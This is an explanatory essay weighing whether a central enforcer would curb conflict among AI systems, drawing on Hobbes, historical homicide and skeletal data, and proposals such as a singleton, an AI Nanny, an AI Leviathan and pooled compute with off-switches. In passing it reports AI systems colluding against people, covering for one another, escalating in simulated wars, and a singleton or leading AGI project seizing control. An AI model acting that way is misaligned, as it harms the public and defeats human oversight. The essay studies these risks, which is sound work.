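# Would a central AI enforcer reduce conflict among AI systems? The evidence from state monopolies on violence

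## The question and the terms it needs

A state has a monopoly on violence when it alone may lawfully use force in a territory and can largely enforce that rule. Many philosophers and social scientists credit this monopoly with making ordinary life much safer, and some people who work on AI safety apply the same reasoning to AI. They expect rival companies and governments to build many powerful AI systems that work for owners whose interests clash. To keep those systems from fighting, they would set up a central enforcer, a single agent or body that can detect attacks by any of the systems and punish or block those attacks, with or without the systems' consent.

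No such enforcer exists for AI systems, so there is little direct evidence, but history is a partial substitute. States have repeatedly taken control of people who previously had no common authority over them, and in some cases scholars can estimate how many people killed one another before and after.

### Hobbes's argument

The classic case for a central enforcer is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English civil wars. He argues in chapter 13 that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength and wit, but not by enough to make anyone safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Similar ability also gives people similar hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want a thing that only one can have, they become enemies.

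Hobbes then names three causes of quarrel: people attack for gain, for safety and for reputation. Much of his argument depends on fear for one's safety, the least obvious of the three. A farmer who is content with his land cannot be sure that his neighbour is content too, so he may decide that it is safest to strike first. Because a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, Hobbes thinks that a purely defensive posture fails in the long run and that even moderate people have to build up their power. He uses "war" to mean a lasting, known readiness to fight, just as "bad weather" means a tendency over many days and not a single shower. Life in this condition is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Much of the damage is work that people never begin, since nobody farms, builds or trades if they cannot count on keeping the results.

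A toy example with invented numbers separates two motives for attacking, gain and fear. Two rivals each choose whether to attack or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim 0. Each rival does better by attacking, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3, the gain motive) or attacks (1 rather than 0, the fear motive). So both attack and each gets 1, when each could have had 3. Game theorists call this a social dilemma.

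If the prize for a one-sided attack falls from 4 to 2, neither rival wants to attack a peaceful neighbour. But each still does better by attacking if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to attack, so suspicion alone can start a fight. An enforcer that takes more than 1 from each attacker, on average, makes holding back the better choice in both versions. If it catches only half of all attackers, the penalty for each one caught has to be above 2. Such an enforcer works by deterrence, which means preventing an act by making its expected punishment outweigh its gain.

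Promises have the same problem. Suppose two people agree that one will deliver now and the other will pay later. In chapter 14 Hobbes argues that without a power over them both, whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow, and any reasonable suspicion voids the deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which rivals would both gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. Hobbes concedes in chapter 15 that cheating is foolish when the other side has already kept its part, even where no state exists, because nobody survives without allies and a known cheat can keep them only through their mistakes. That leaves some room for people to police one another without a ruler, though he did not think it enough for peace.

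Hobbes's remedy, in chapter 17, is a common power. A small alliance is not enough, because a few extra fighters on the other side can tip the balance and so invite an attack. A large crowd without a single direction will quarrel, and people who unite under a leader for one war will fight each other once it ends. So everyone must permanently hand over their strength to one person or one assembly. The subjects make this promise to each other, and each gives up the right to govern himself on condition that the rest do the same. A ruler can also take power by conquest, and Hobbes still counts the result as a commonwealth.

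The German sociologist Max Weber later gave the common power its standard definition. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) described the state as a body of people who successfully claim a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in the area they live in. He defined the state by its means because he thought no list of purposes would pick it out. Other people, such as a bodyguard or a householder fighting off a burglar, may still use force, but only as far as the state permits. The word "successfully" makes the monopoly a matter of degree, since a government may claim it over a whole country but enforce it in only half.

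Hobbes had few facts to support his argument. He pointed to the locks on his readers' doors, to civil wars, and to peoples in America who, he believed, had no government. He conceded that the war of all against all had never existed everywhere at once. The psychologist Steven Pinker used data to make the argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), where he compared rates of violent death before and after states took control and reported very large falls. He named the state's monopoly on force as one of five historical causes of the decline. Other scholars dispute both his figures and his explanation.

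### What the homicide rate measures

Much of the evidence takes the form of a homicide rate, the number of unlawful killings per 100,000 people per year. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) gathers the modern figures from governments. UNODC's *Global Study on Homicide*, published in 2023, put the number of victims worldwide in 2021 at about 458,000. With roughly 7.9 billion people alive that year, the sum is

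458,000 ÷ 7,900,000,000 × 100,000 ≈ 5.8.

National rates vary widely around that average. Jamaica's rate of 53.3 in 2022 was more than two hundred times Japan's rate of 0.23 in 2021. The world rate fell from 5.9 in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions*.

Dividing by population lets us compare a village with an empire, but in a very small group a single death can change the rate a lot. One killing in twenty years among 100 people is a rate of 50 per 100,000 per year, close to Jamaica's, but if the victim had survived, the rate would have been zero.

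UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026) defines a death as a homicide if it meets three conditions: one person killed another, the killer intended to kill or seriously injure, and the killing was unlawful. The exclusions listed in UNODC's *Global Study on Homicide 2013* are suicide, deaths through recklessness or negligence, justifiable killings such as self-defence, killings in the course of lawful state action, and killings directly related to war.

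The exclusion of war matters most for a test of Hobbes, because a comparison that uses homicide alone would miss even very large changes in conflict deaths. UNODC counted an average of about 440,000 homicides and about 94,000 deaths in armed conflict a year worldwide between 2019 and 2021. Recorded conflict deaths then rose by more than 95 per cent from 2021 to 2022.

The definition excludes lawful executions by governments. UNODC's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) explicitly includes extrajudicial killings and deaths from excessive police force. But the numbers come mainly from each government's own police, courts and health offices, and a government that murders its opponents has little reason to report those deaths. Even honest governments often lack the records, because fewer than half of the World Health Organization's member states have a well-functioning system for registering deaths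 and their causes. If a country has supplied only one figure since 2000, UNODC uses that rate for every missing year when it estimates regional totals.

The homicide rate therefore mostly measures private killing. A ruler could lower it while sending more of his subjects to die in wars or killing more of them himself. It also leaves out nonfatal beatings, robbery and threats, which are a large part of the insecurity Hobbes described.

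### Enforcers, arbitrators and mediators

Writers on both states and AI sometimes confuse three kinds of third party: enforcers, arbitrators and mediators. Suppose two farmers quarrel over a stream that both use for irrigation. A police officer who arrests whichever farmer wrecks the other's pump is an enforcer, and can act without either farmer's consent. A retired judge whom both farmers ask to divide the water, and whose ruling a court will uphold, is an arbitrator. A neighbour who carries offers back and forth until they agree on a split is a mediator. The neighbour cannot punish a farmer who walks out of the talks.

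Hobbes's theory includes mediators, arbitrators and enforcers. In chapter 15 he asks that people who mediate peace have safe passage, and that people in a dispute submit to an arbitrator who gains nothing from either side's victory. But by his own reasoning, an agreement to accept a ruling is a promise about the future and is only as reliable as the power that enforces it, so an arbitrator needs an enforcer. A mediator can work without one if both sides want a deal and the deal gives neither a reason to cheat afterwards.

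In AI research, "mediator" can also mean a program that makes moves on behalf of any player who chooses to delegate to it. Such a program may be very effective, but it is still a mediator as long as it cannot punish players who stay out. We can learn little about such a program from evidence that police reduce killing.

An enforcer doesn't have to be lawful either. UNODC reports that areas of São Paulo, Brazil, dominated by one criminal organisation, the Primeiro Comando da Capital, have had fewer violent crimes. The organisation lacks the legitimacy that Weber's definition requires, but it appears to have something like the control. Any proposal for an AI enforcer has to settle both whether the enforcer can stop attacks and who has given it the right to do so.

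### What conflict among AI systems could consist of

Interactions among AI systems can go wrong in several ways, and an enforcer would help with only some of them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort these failures by the systems' objectives and by whether people want the systems to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when systems share a goal and still get in each other's way. The same researchers trained one language model on the American rule that drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian rule that they pull to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models could not have learned which side to choose from a threat of punishment. Hobbes made a similar point about bees and ants. They live together peacefully without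 a ruler, he thought, because what is good for each is also good for the group.

Conflict arises when systems have different goals and end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them at no cost to the others. This is a broad definition, and it takes in an overfished lake as well as a war. The part that concerns an enforcer is narrower: AI systems harming one another's interests at a cost to both sides. The harm could take several forms:

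- sabotage, such as breaking into a rival system to cut its operating capacity
- theft of computing power, money or data
- cyberattacks, or the threat of them, to extort concessions
- war by proxy, in which AI systems plan or carry out attacks for the states or companies that own them.

Proxy war can occur even when every AI system obeys its owner. Hammond and colleagues point out that making each system faithful to its owner will not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. They cite a 2024 experiment in which language models ran eight simulated nations. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even when the scenario started neutral and peaceful options were available. The models are now old and no real lives were at stake, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the worry than as an estimate of the danger.

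Collusion is the reverse problem, in which AI systems cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Pricing programs might together keep prices high for customers, or a system set to check another's work might cover for it. Collusion matters here because some proposals would make a coalition of AI systems the enforcer. Its members would have to cooperate closely to restrain an attacker, and they could use the same cooperation against people.

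Most of these harms could occur without anyone dying. The homicide rate can measure how states affected violence among humans, but a test of an AI enforcer would have to count something else, such as attempted attacks, destroyed resources or broken agreements.

### The four claims

Anyone who wants to argue from the history of states to a central enforcer for AI has to defend four separate claims.

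1. **Killing fell when states took control.** The comparison has to include deaths in war and deaths at the hands of governments, as well as private homicide.

2. **The monopoly on force caused much of the fall.** States often came with towns, trade, courts and writing. If one of those made people less violent, then an enforcer with nothing but force at its disposal would copy the wrong part of the state.

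3. **The gain was worth the cost.** Would-be rulers fought wars to win their monopolies, and the winners then held power over people who could no longer resist them. A person can agree that enforcement reduces violence among subjects and still reject it on this ground.

4. **AI systems are similar enough to the people and states in the record.** Hobbes reasoned about creatures of nearly equal strength who fear death, care about their reputation and cannot rely on one another's promises. Each of those traits may be missing in AI systems, or present in a different degree. If the likeness is too weak, history gives no verdict either way, and the case for an enforcer has to rest on theory and on experiments with AI systems themselves. It also matters which human beings the systems resemble. Hobbes observed that kings have no common power above them and stand like gladiators with their weapons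 pointed at one another, yet he thought this condition far less miserable than war among individuals, because kings protect the industry of their subjects. An AI system that runs a country's defences may have more in common with one of his kings than with one of his subjects.

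## Proposals for AI enforcers and mediators

Proposals for keeping powerful AI systems at peace range from a world authority that nobody could resist to a service that two companies can hire to settle a building dispute. They differ in who controls the use of force, what the enforcer monitors, what it does to offenders, and who can overrule it. Most are short sketches that leave at least one of these questions unanswered, though they often describe the dangers frankly.

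### One authority above all others

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it can control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could threaten it. Bostrom also counts a moral code, if it spread to everyone and its followers could enforce it on one another.

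The version closest to Hobbes is a superintelligence that only enforces certain background conditions, such as everyone's security. People and AI systems could pursue clashing goals, as citizens of a liberal state do, and might hardly notice the enforcer from day to day. But its restraint would be its own choice. To guarantee security, it would have to be able to detect and defeat an attack by any of its subjects, and with those abilities it could do much more. Bostrom lists better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, among the technologies that might help a singleton to form, but he does not say what the singleton would do to an attacker.

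He thinks a good singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve among themselves. His first example is arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows. Another is that a state or a single person could gain a decisive technological lead and use it against everyone else.

Bostrom stresses that states can go bad too, but if a singleton (a single authority over the whole world) goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad". A badly run state today has neighbours that may overtake or invade it. Some of its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to places that do better. A singleton has no neighbours, so these checks would be missing. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, which would give some protection against stagnation but wouldn't help if the singleton was bad from the start. Its inhabitants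 could control it through elections, but the definition doesn't require that, and he warns that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanent.

A singleton could also arise without anyone planning it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work. By default, the project's board would decide whose instructions the AI follows. If the AI then quickly designed much better AI, the project might gain enough of a lead to disarm other countries and stop them from building their own advanced AI. This depends on how fast and how concentrated AI progress will be, which nobody knows.

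Forethought's conclusions about who should be able to overrule such a project are tentative. It would prefer several democratic governments to one government or a company, because the partners could resist if one of them turned authoritarian. Each country's share of the vote would be fixed, so that no country could gain votes by creating large numbers of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after a set number of years, so that the members had to renegotiate it. Countries left out might still steal the AI or attack the project, so Forethought recommends giving them large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty.

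In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, and it would be designed to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. The Nanny would have a strong inhibition against doing anything a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. But the Nanny would judge what people would oppose, so nobody else could reliably overrule it.

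Goertzel admits that the Nanny might misread its goals, including the goal of listening to people who point out the mistake. He is less worried that it would become a tyrant, because he thinks "power corrupts" describes human psychology and a machine built to pursue fixed goals has no reason to turn greedy. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a superintelligence with good values. If they are right, the Nanny cannot give people more time to work on those problems, because its builders would have to solve them first.

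### A coalition of AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposes spreading force among many AI systems. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish and deceptive systems over well-behaved ones. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. Hendrycks therefore wants cooperating systems, with help from people, to band together against any system that attacks or exploits the rest. He calls this group an AI Leviathan.

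His model comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. In many primate species, the strongest male takes the best food and most of the mates. Boehm argued that the weaker members of human groups often reversed this pattern by joining forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. He called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy. Weapons made this reversal easier, since a small person with a weapon can kill a large one.

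The scheme works only while no single agent is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose five AI systems hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the total power (invented figures). The other four can restrain the strongest by 70 to 30, but not if it grows to 55 per cent. Even at 40 per cent, it could overpower the others if a rival with 25 per cent stayed neutral, because the remaining three would have only 35. Hendrycks notes that wealth is often extremely concentrated at the top, and that a coalition would be less effective if power among AI systems were concentrated in the same way. AI systems may also be hard to destroy, in which case a weak system could not threaten a strong one as a weak person with a weapon can threaten a strong person.

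Hendrycks describes members delegating their power in exchange for protection, but he does not say whether a member could take it back. Hobbes would probably not have called this a Leviathan, because his subjects give up their power permanently. If members could take their power back, the closest human precedent is a small band that polices its own members. Statistics about what happened when states took over such bands would then be evidence about a different institution.

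He also does not specify what the coalition would monitor or how it would punish. He asks developers to build the technical means for AI systems with different goals to cooperate transparently. He wants this done soon because early design mistakes are hard to remove later. His example is the internet, whose designers did not plan for security, so its users have depended on patches ever since.

Hendrycks treats collusion against people as the most serious danger and says it would be catastrophic. He therefore wants people to remain part of the arrangement, but he doubts they have much to offer advanced AI systems in return. He suggests, among other things, building systems that cannot function properly unless people are doing well, though he expects competition to lead eventually to ways around that. He still thinks it plausible that a group of AI systems with differing goals would be less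 risky than one powerful system.

### Pooled computing power with many off-switches

A 2026 plan relies on control of specialised chips. Advanced AI needs large numbers of them for training and running models, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Under the plan, member states would create an international body and move most of the chips used for the most advanced AI into a few secure sites. The body would develop AI there, monitor everything that passed between the AI systems and the outside world, and share the resulting technology among the members.

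Both the body and its members could enforce the rules. The body would cut off an offending state first from the most advanced models, then from all advanced models, and finally from much of its general computing power. Heavier sanctions would need more votes. The member states would hold remote off-switches for the chips, and perhaps 30 per cent of them could use these to halt a project even against the body's wishes. In a group of 20 countries, any six would be enough. As a last resort, a single state could bomb the sites, which the members would deliberately build far from cities.

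This enforcer is unusual because its members never disarm. It would have no monopoly in Weber's sense, since every well-armed member could destroy its main asset. That protects the members if someone captures the body, but it also means six countries could repeatedly stop work that the other 14 considered safe and useful. The low threshold makes sense if a wrongful shutdown does much less harm than a missed danger. That may be true of training a new model, but it is less clearly true once hospitals, banks and armies depend on AI running at those sites.

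The plan's author admits that governments and companies would resist it and that pooling so much computing power would create a new danger. The safeguards include legal rules that would let the body use advanced AI only for narrow purposes and let a parliament dismiss its executive. Monitoring would also be difficult because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. The body would have to keep lowering the threshold at which it supervises work, which would extend its reach. The author is also unsure whether the strategy for carrying out the plan would do more good than harm, because it includes warning countries in advance that others may intervene against their AI projects, first with market restrictions, then with cyberattacks and sabotage, and in extreme cases with missiles.

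### Negotiators, arbitrators and monitors

The weaker proposals are meant to make agreements easier to reach and check, while leaving most of the force with whoever holds it now. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* includes three tools of this kind, for negotiation, arbitration and monitoring.

In automated negotiation, each side has an AI delegate that learns what its owner wants. The delegates talk through a neutral AI mediator, which hears confidential information from both sides, looks for a deal that both would like, and proposes it without revealing what either has said. Either side can refuse. Forethought points to theorems showing that a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator unless the designers give up many good deals. The realistic goal is to make lying rarely worthwhile. Researchers have begun to test mediators on language models.

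Automated arbitration has more power to enforce an outcome. Two parties agree in advance to send any dispute to an AI adjudicator, which reads the contract and confirms its interpretation with both of them. If a dispute arises, the adjudicator collects records, interviews each side, simulates a debate between the reasonable positions and gives a decision with reasons. It could then carry out the decision by releasing money that the parties had deposited with a third party in escrow. A party that submits faked evidence would pay an extra penalty. The loser could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, then a larger one for a review by human auditors, and finally go to court.

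How much an escrow can deter depends on the size of the deposit. Say two companies promise not to break into each other's systems, each deposits $10 million, and the adjudicator catches 70 per cent of break-ins. A company that cheats then expects to lose $7 million. That should deter a theft worth $5 million but not one worth $20 million. Deterring the larger theft would take a deposit of about $29 million. For a prize such as lasting military superiority, no rival could deposit enough. So escrow suits ordinary commercial disputes much better than the conflicts that lead people to propose a singleton.

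Rivals often refuse inspections because the inspectors would learn their secrets. Confidential monitoring addresses this problem by having two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor examines one side's private data, reports its answers to both sides along with how much it trusts the access it had, and then deletes the data. It cannot punish cheating, but it can tell the other side when to stop cooperating.

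Forethought concedes that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not yet possible and that nobody can yet verify that an adjudicator is neutral to the standard required. Tools for secret cooperation can also help people with harmful aims, and the sketches mention uses such as price-fixing, running criminal networks and plotting coups. Forethought still expects some versions to be worth building, partly because it thinks someone will otherwise build them with less care.

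The American Arbitration Association already offers a very limited form of AI arbitration. *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (November 2025) announced the service for two-party construction disputes that need no oral testimony. The AI summarises the submissions, the parties correct the summary, and the AI drafts a decision that a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The service relies on the courts to compel a loser to pay. The association says it cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent.

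By March 2026 the service had not produced any awards. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, attributes this partly to the requirement that both parties agree to use it, either in their contract or after the dispute has begun. It was early to judge a new service, and a party that expects to lose may have other reasons for preferring a slower process. But all opt-in schemes depend on both parties' consent, and this is a greater weakness when one party intends to attack the other.

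### Rules written into code

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) is a design for AI agents that have different owners and do business with one another online. It divides power among three branches. The agents vote on rules for their shared work and issue them as smart contracts, which are publicly readable programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Software carries out the work within those contracts, and humans judge violations. Humans also write the basic constitution, which the agents cannot change.

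An agent has to file a tamper-proof record of what it did before anyone evaluates its work. A monitoring program compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and freezes the task if the difference is too great. A human panel of at least five members can lift the freeze or order a sanction. Every agent has a registered human owner who has put down a deposit and who bears the penalty. The panel can also penalise one of its own members by a two-thirds majority.

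Ruan and Zhang state the deterrence condition as a formula. In words, cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × deposit × share of the deposit forfeited > gain from cheating.

If cheating has a 50 per cent chance of being detected and a detected cheater forfeits 80 per cent of a $1,000 deposit, the expected loss is $400, so the scheme deters only cheating that would bring in less than that. An owner willing to lose the deposit can keep cheating until caught.

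AgentCity may fail to detect small groups of colluding agents, or agents that collude only on the most important votes. A company that supplies the underlying language model could corrupt many agents at once. If the human panel fails and most agents are hostile, nothing would stop the agents from passing harmful rules, which the software would then carry out. The design also has no defence against attackers who never joined, and it relies on the blockchain's own security to stop attacks on the network. Ruan and Zhang planned a test with up to 1,000 agents, some of them adversarial, and registered their predictions in advance, but they had not yet chosen its main language model.

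### Control that a government already exercises

Those designs remained mostly proposals, but the United States government showed in June 2026 that it could take a leading model off the market. The Brennan Center (2026) described a federal ban that month on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The measure went further in practice, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the government revoked public access to Fable over security fears.

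Earlier that month, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a supposedly voluntary system. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and then to design a process for developers to submit unreleased models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a clause under which nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Seeing a competitor's release restricted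 in this way gives other developers good reason to treat government requests as mandatory.

This arrangement has the clearest sanction of any in this section, but its rules are the hardest to establish. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says that the administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Congress can change the law and the courts can hear a challenge, but a standard is hard to contest when nobody outside the process can read it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider pattern of governing through broad executive discretion.

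The control is also an incomplete way to prevent conflict among AI systems. It acts on companies, mostly when they release a model, and would not by itself detect one released system attacking another. It does not bind Chinese developers in the same way, and Stratfor warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. An enforcer that restrains only some competitors can make the others relatively stronger, which gives the restrained ones a reason to resist.

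The table ranks the designs by how much force a single decision-maker could use alone, from most to least. The middle of the ranking is debatable, because it compares worldwide control of computing power with one government's control over its own companies.

| Design | Who holds force | What the enforcer watches | Sanction | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One supreme agency | Any threat to its supremacy; possibly everything | Left open | Nobody outside; its inhabitants, if its structure lets them |
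| AI Nanny | One machine with robots, for up to 200 years | The whole world, especially new technology | Blocks dangerous technology | Nobody reliably; the machine judges what people would oppose |
| Pooled computing power | An international body, and each armed member state | Chips, and all AI contact with the outside world | Loss of models, then of computing power; bombing as a last resort | About 30 per cent of members, or one state by force |
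| US control of model releases | One national government | Models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | Withdrawal or limited release | Courts and Congress |
| AI Leviathan | Many AI systems jointly, with human members | Left open | Joint action against the offender | A member stronger than the rest combined; people, if the systems still depend on them |
| AgentCity | Code and a human panel, over enrolled agents only | Records of each task, voting patterns | Freezing, lost deposit, lower reputation | The human panel |
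| AI arbitration | Courts, or an escrow holder | Evidence about one dispute | Payment or lost deposit | Human arbitrators and courts |
| AI negotiation and monitoring | Nobody | What the parties choose to share | None; the other side can walk away | Either party, by refusing |

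## How far killing fell as states took control

To measure how much killing fell under states, we need a figure for the time before them. Stateless societies seldom kept records, so scholars rely on skeletons and on counts by anthropologists who lived among stateless peoples or interviewed them. Written records are more detailed but start late. In Europe they allow estimates from about 1200, when people there already had kings and courts. No single series covers the whole change from stateless life to the modern state.

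### Skeletons and stateless societies

Archaeologists can estimate the share of deaths that were violent by counting the skeletons in a cemetery that have an arrowhead lodged in a bone or an unhealed weapon fracture, then dividing by the total number of skeletons. The estimate may be too low, because a knife wound to the stomach often leaves no mark on bone. In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley graphed nine archaeological cases and concluded that war probably caused between 7 and 40 per cent of prehistoric deaths. Pinker combined Keeley's cases with a list by the economist Samuel Bowles to get 21 cases, with an average of 15 per cent.

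We can turn a share of deaths into a yearly rate by assuming a lifespan. If people live for 30 years on average, about one in 30 dies each year, or 3,333 per 100,000. If 15 per cent of those deaths are violent, the rate is

3,333 × 0.15 ≈ 500 per 100,000 per year,

which is more than nine times Jamaica's homicide rate in 2022. Pinker's ethnographic figures are similar. He reports an average of 524 war deaths per 100,000 people per year in stateless societies, compared with 144 for Germany in the twentieth century, including both world wars.

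Ferguson (2013), in *Pinker's List*, checked each of the 21 cases and rejected seven. One had no violent deaths. Three had a single violent death each, which is poor evidence of war because it could have been an ordinary murder. The other three were duplicates. For example, Vedbaek and Bogebakken are listed separately but are the same Danish cemetery.

Excluding these cases does not lower the average. By the percentages in Ferguson's chapter, the remaining 14 cases average about 17 per cent, partly because three of the excluded ones had rates between 0 and 2.3 per cent. His better objection is that the list over-represents unusually violent places. The highest figure, 60 per cent, comes from Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers massacred 486 people in the fourteenth century, apparently all at once. It makes little sense to average the share of a village killed in one attack with figures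 from cemeteries that people used for generations. Without Crow Creek, the average is about 14 per cent.

The next highest figure is for Jebel Sahaba on the Nile, where 24 of 59 skeletons had pieces of worked stone in or near them. But most of the pieces were plain chips and flakes, and some lay inside skulls that had no entry wound. One specialist in ancient bones accepts only four violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons. Using his count, and still excluding Crow Creek, the average drops to around 12 per cent.

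Many of the remaining cases come from regions, such as the Pacific coast of North America, that archaeologists already knew to be exceptionally violent. By contrast, only one of 173 skeletons from the southern Great Plains before AD 500 shows signs of a violent death. A few peaceful sites or a few massacres can't establish the average, so in a companion chapter Ferguson surveyed the whole early record of Europe and the Near East. He concluded that war began there sporadically and developed as societies became larger, more settled and more hierarchical.

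Both sides have since claimed support from a 2016 review by José María Gómez and colleagues. In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson points to its finding that killings made up only about 2 per cent of deaths in the Old World's Palaeolithic populations and the early populations of the Americas. Pinker (2022) says the review confirmed his main comparison between stateless societies and states. They could both be right if killing was fairly uncommon among the earliest foragers, rose among later and more crowded stateless peoples, and fell again under states.

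Even the low figure of 2 per cent of deaths, with the same 30-year lifespan, works out at about 67 killings per 100,000 people per year. The homicides and conflict deaths that UNODC counted worldwide between 2019 and 2021 come to about 7. If the bones are a fair sample of the dead, the rate of killing has fallen roughly tenfold by Ferguson's preferred figure and roughly seventyfold by Pinker's.

Evidence on foragers in recent centuries is no more settled. *Hunter-gatherers on the best-seller list* (Lee 2014) finds serious flaws in how Pinker and like-minded writers use it. According to the blog essay *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence*, the anthropologist Douglas Fry classed only 38 per cent of nomadic forager societies in one sample as warring. In another sample, about half the societies had no recorded killing by more than one attacker. But the blogger became less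 sure of both results after learning of a 2025 critique by Luke Glowacki.

### Larger populations lose a smaller share

Two papers published in 2017 accept that states lose a smaller share of their people to war, but argue that we should expect this of any large population. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt compared 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 stateless human societies, and the countries that fought in the two world wars. Among both chimpanzees and humans, larger populations lost a smaller average percentage of their members to conflict each year.

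Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, put the argument in mathematical form. The number of people who take part in a war, *W*, depends on the population, *P*, and the number of casualties, *C*, depends on *W*:

*W* = *a* × *P*^*X* and *C* = *b* × *W*^*Y*.

If *X* is below 1, a larger society sends a smaller share of its people to war, for instance because a huge army is hard to feed and organise. With invented values of *X* = 3/4, *a* = 1 and one death for every ten fighters, a society of 10,000 sends 1,000 fighters and loses 100, or 1 per cent of its population. A country of 100 million following the same rule sends a million and loses 100,000, or 0.1 per cent, which is a tenth of the smaller society's share.

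Oka and colleagues used data on more than 400 conflicts and 295 societies, going back to 2500 BC, according to Inverse. After adjusting for population, they found no difference between small societies and states in how heavily they invested in war or how deadly their wars were. Nam Kim, a member of the team, told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that people in present-day states are not necessarily more or less violent than people in smaller societies. States also do not seem to be much more restrained towards the enemy. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* found only a weak link between social complexity and such killing in a sample of many cultures.

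These papers and Pinker disagree largely about which question to ask. Population size matters a great deal when asking whether people have become gentler, but the share killed is the right measure of how likely a person is to die in a war, whatever explains that share. In the example above, 100 million people could instead live in 10,000 separate societies of 10,000 each. If each society fought a war, a million people would die, ten times as many as in the single large country's war.

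The scaling argument doesn't undermine the fall in killing, since someone proposing an enforcer presumably cares about the risk of being killed. But it does make it harder to tell whether government or the size of societies caused the fall, because the two usually grew together.

### Skull injuries in the ancient Middle East

A better test would follow one region from before its first states formed until long after. Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, attempted this with 3,539 skeletons from what are now Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Syria, Lebanon, Israel and Jordan. They looked for weapon wounds and for injuries to the skull above where a hat brim would sit, because accidents usually damage the area below that line. They left out children under 15 and found such injuries on 323 skeletons, or 9.1 per cent.

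This measures violence rather than killing. It includes healed wounds, so someone who survived a blow to the head counts the same as someone who died of one. It also misses nearly all soft-tissue injuries.

Injuries were less common in the Neolithic period, when people were taking up farming, and peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BC, when the first cities and some weak early states appeared. The injury rate then fell during the Early and Middle Bronze Ages, from about 3300 to 1500 BC, as states gained firmer control over their territory and wrote law codes. It rose again between 1500 and 400 BC, a time of drought and collapsing states, followed by conquering empires such as Assyria.

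Violence peaked as the first states formed, fell for a long time, and then rose again in a period that ended with empires larger than any before them. The long fall fits the idea that capable states reduce violence, but the series as a whole doesn't support a simple rule that violence falls as state control grows.

The sample is large overall but uneven:

| Period | Approximate dates (BC) | Skeletons |
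|---|---|---|
| Neolithic (with some earlier remains) | 12,000–4500 | 1,186 |
| Chalcolithic | 4500–3300 | 581 |
| Early Bronze Age | 3300–2000 | 1,175 |
| Middle Bronze Age | 2000–1550 | 199 |
| Late Bronze Age | 1550–1200 | 65 |
| Iron Age | 1200–400 | 333 |

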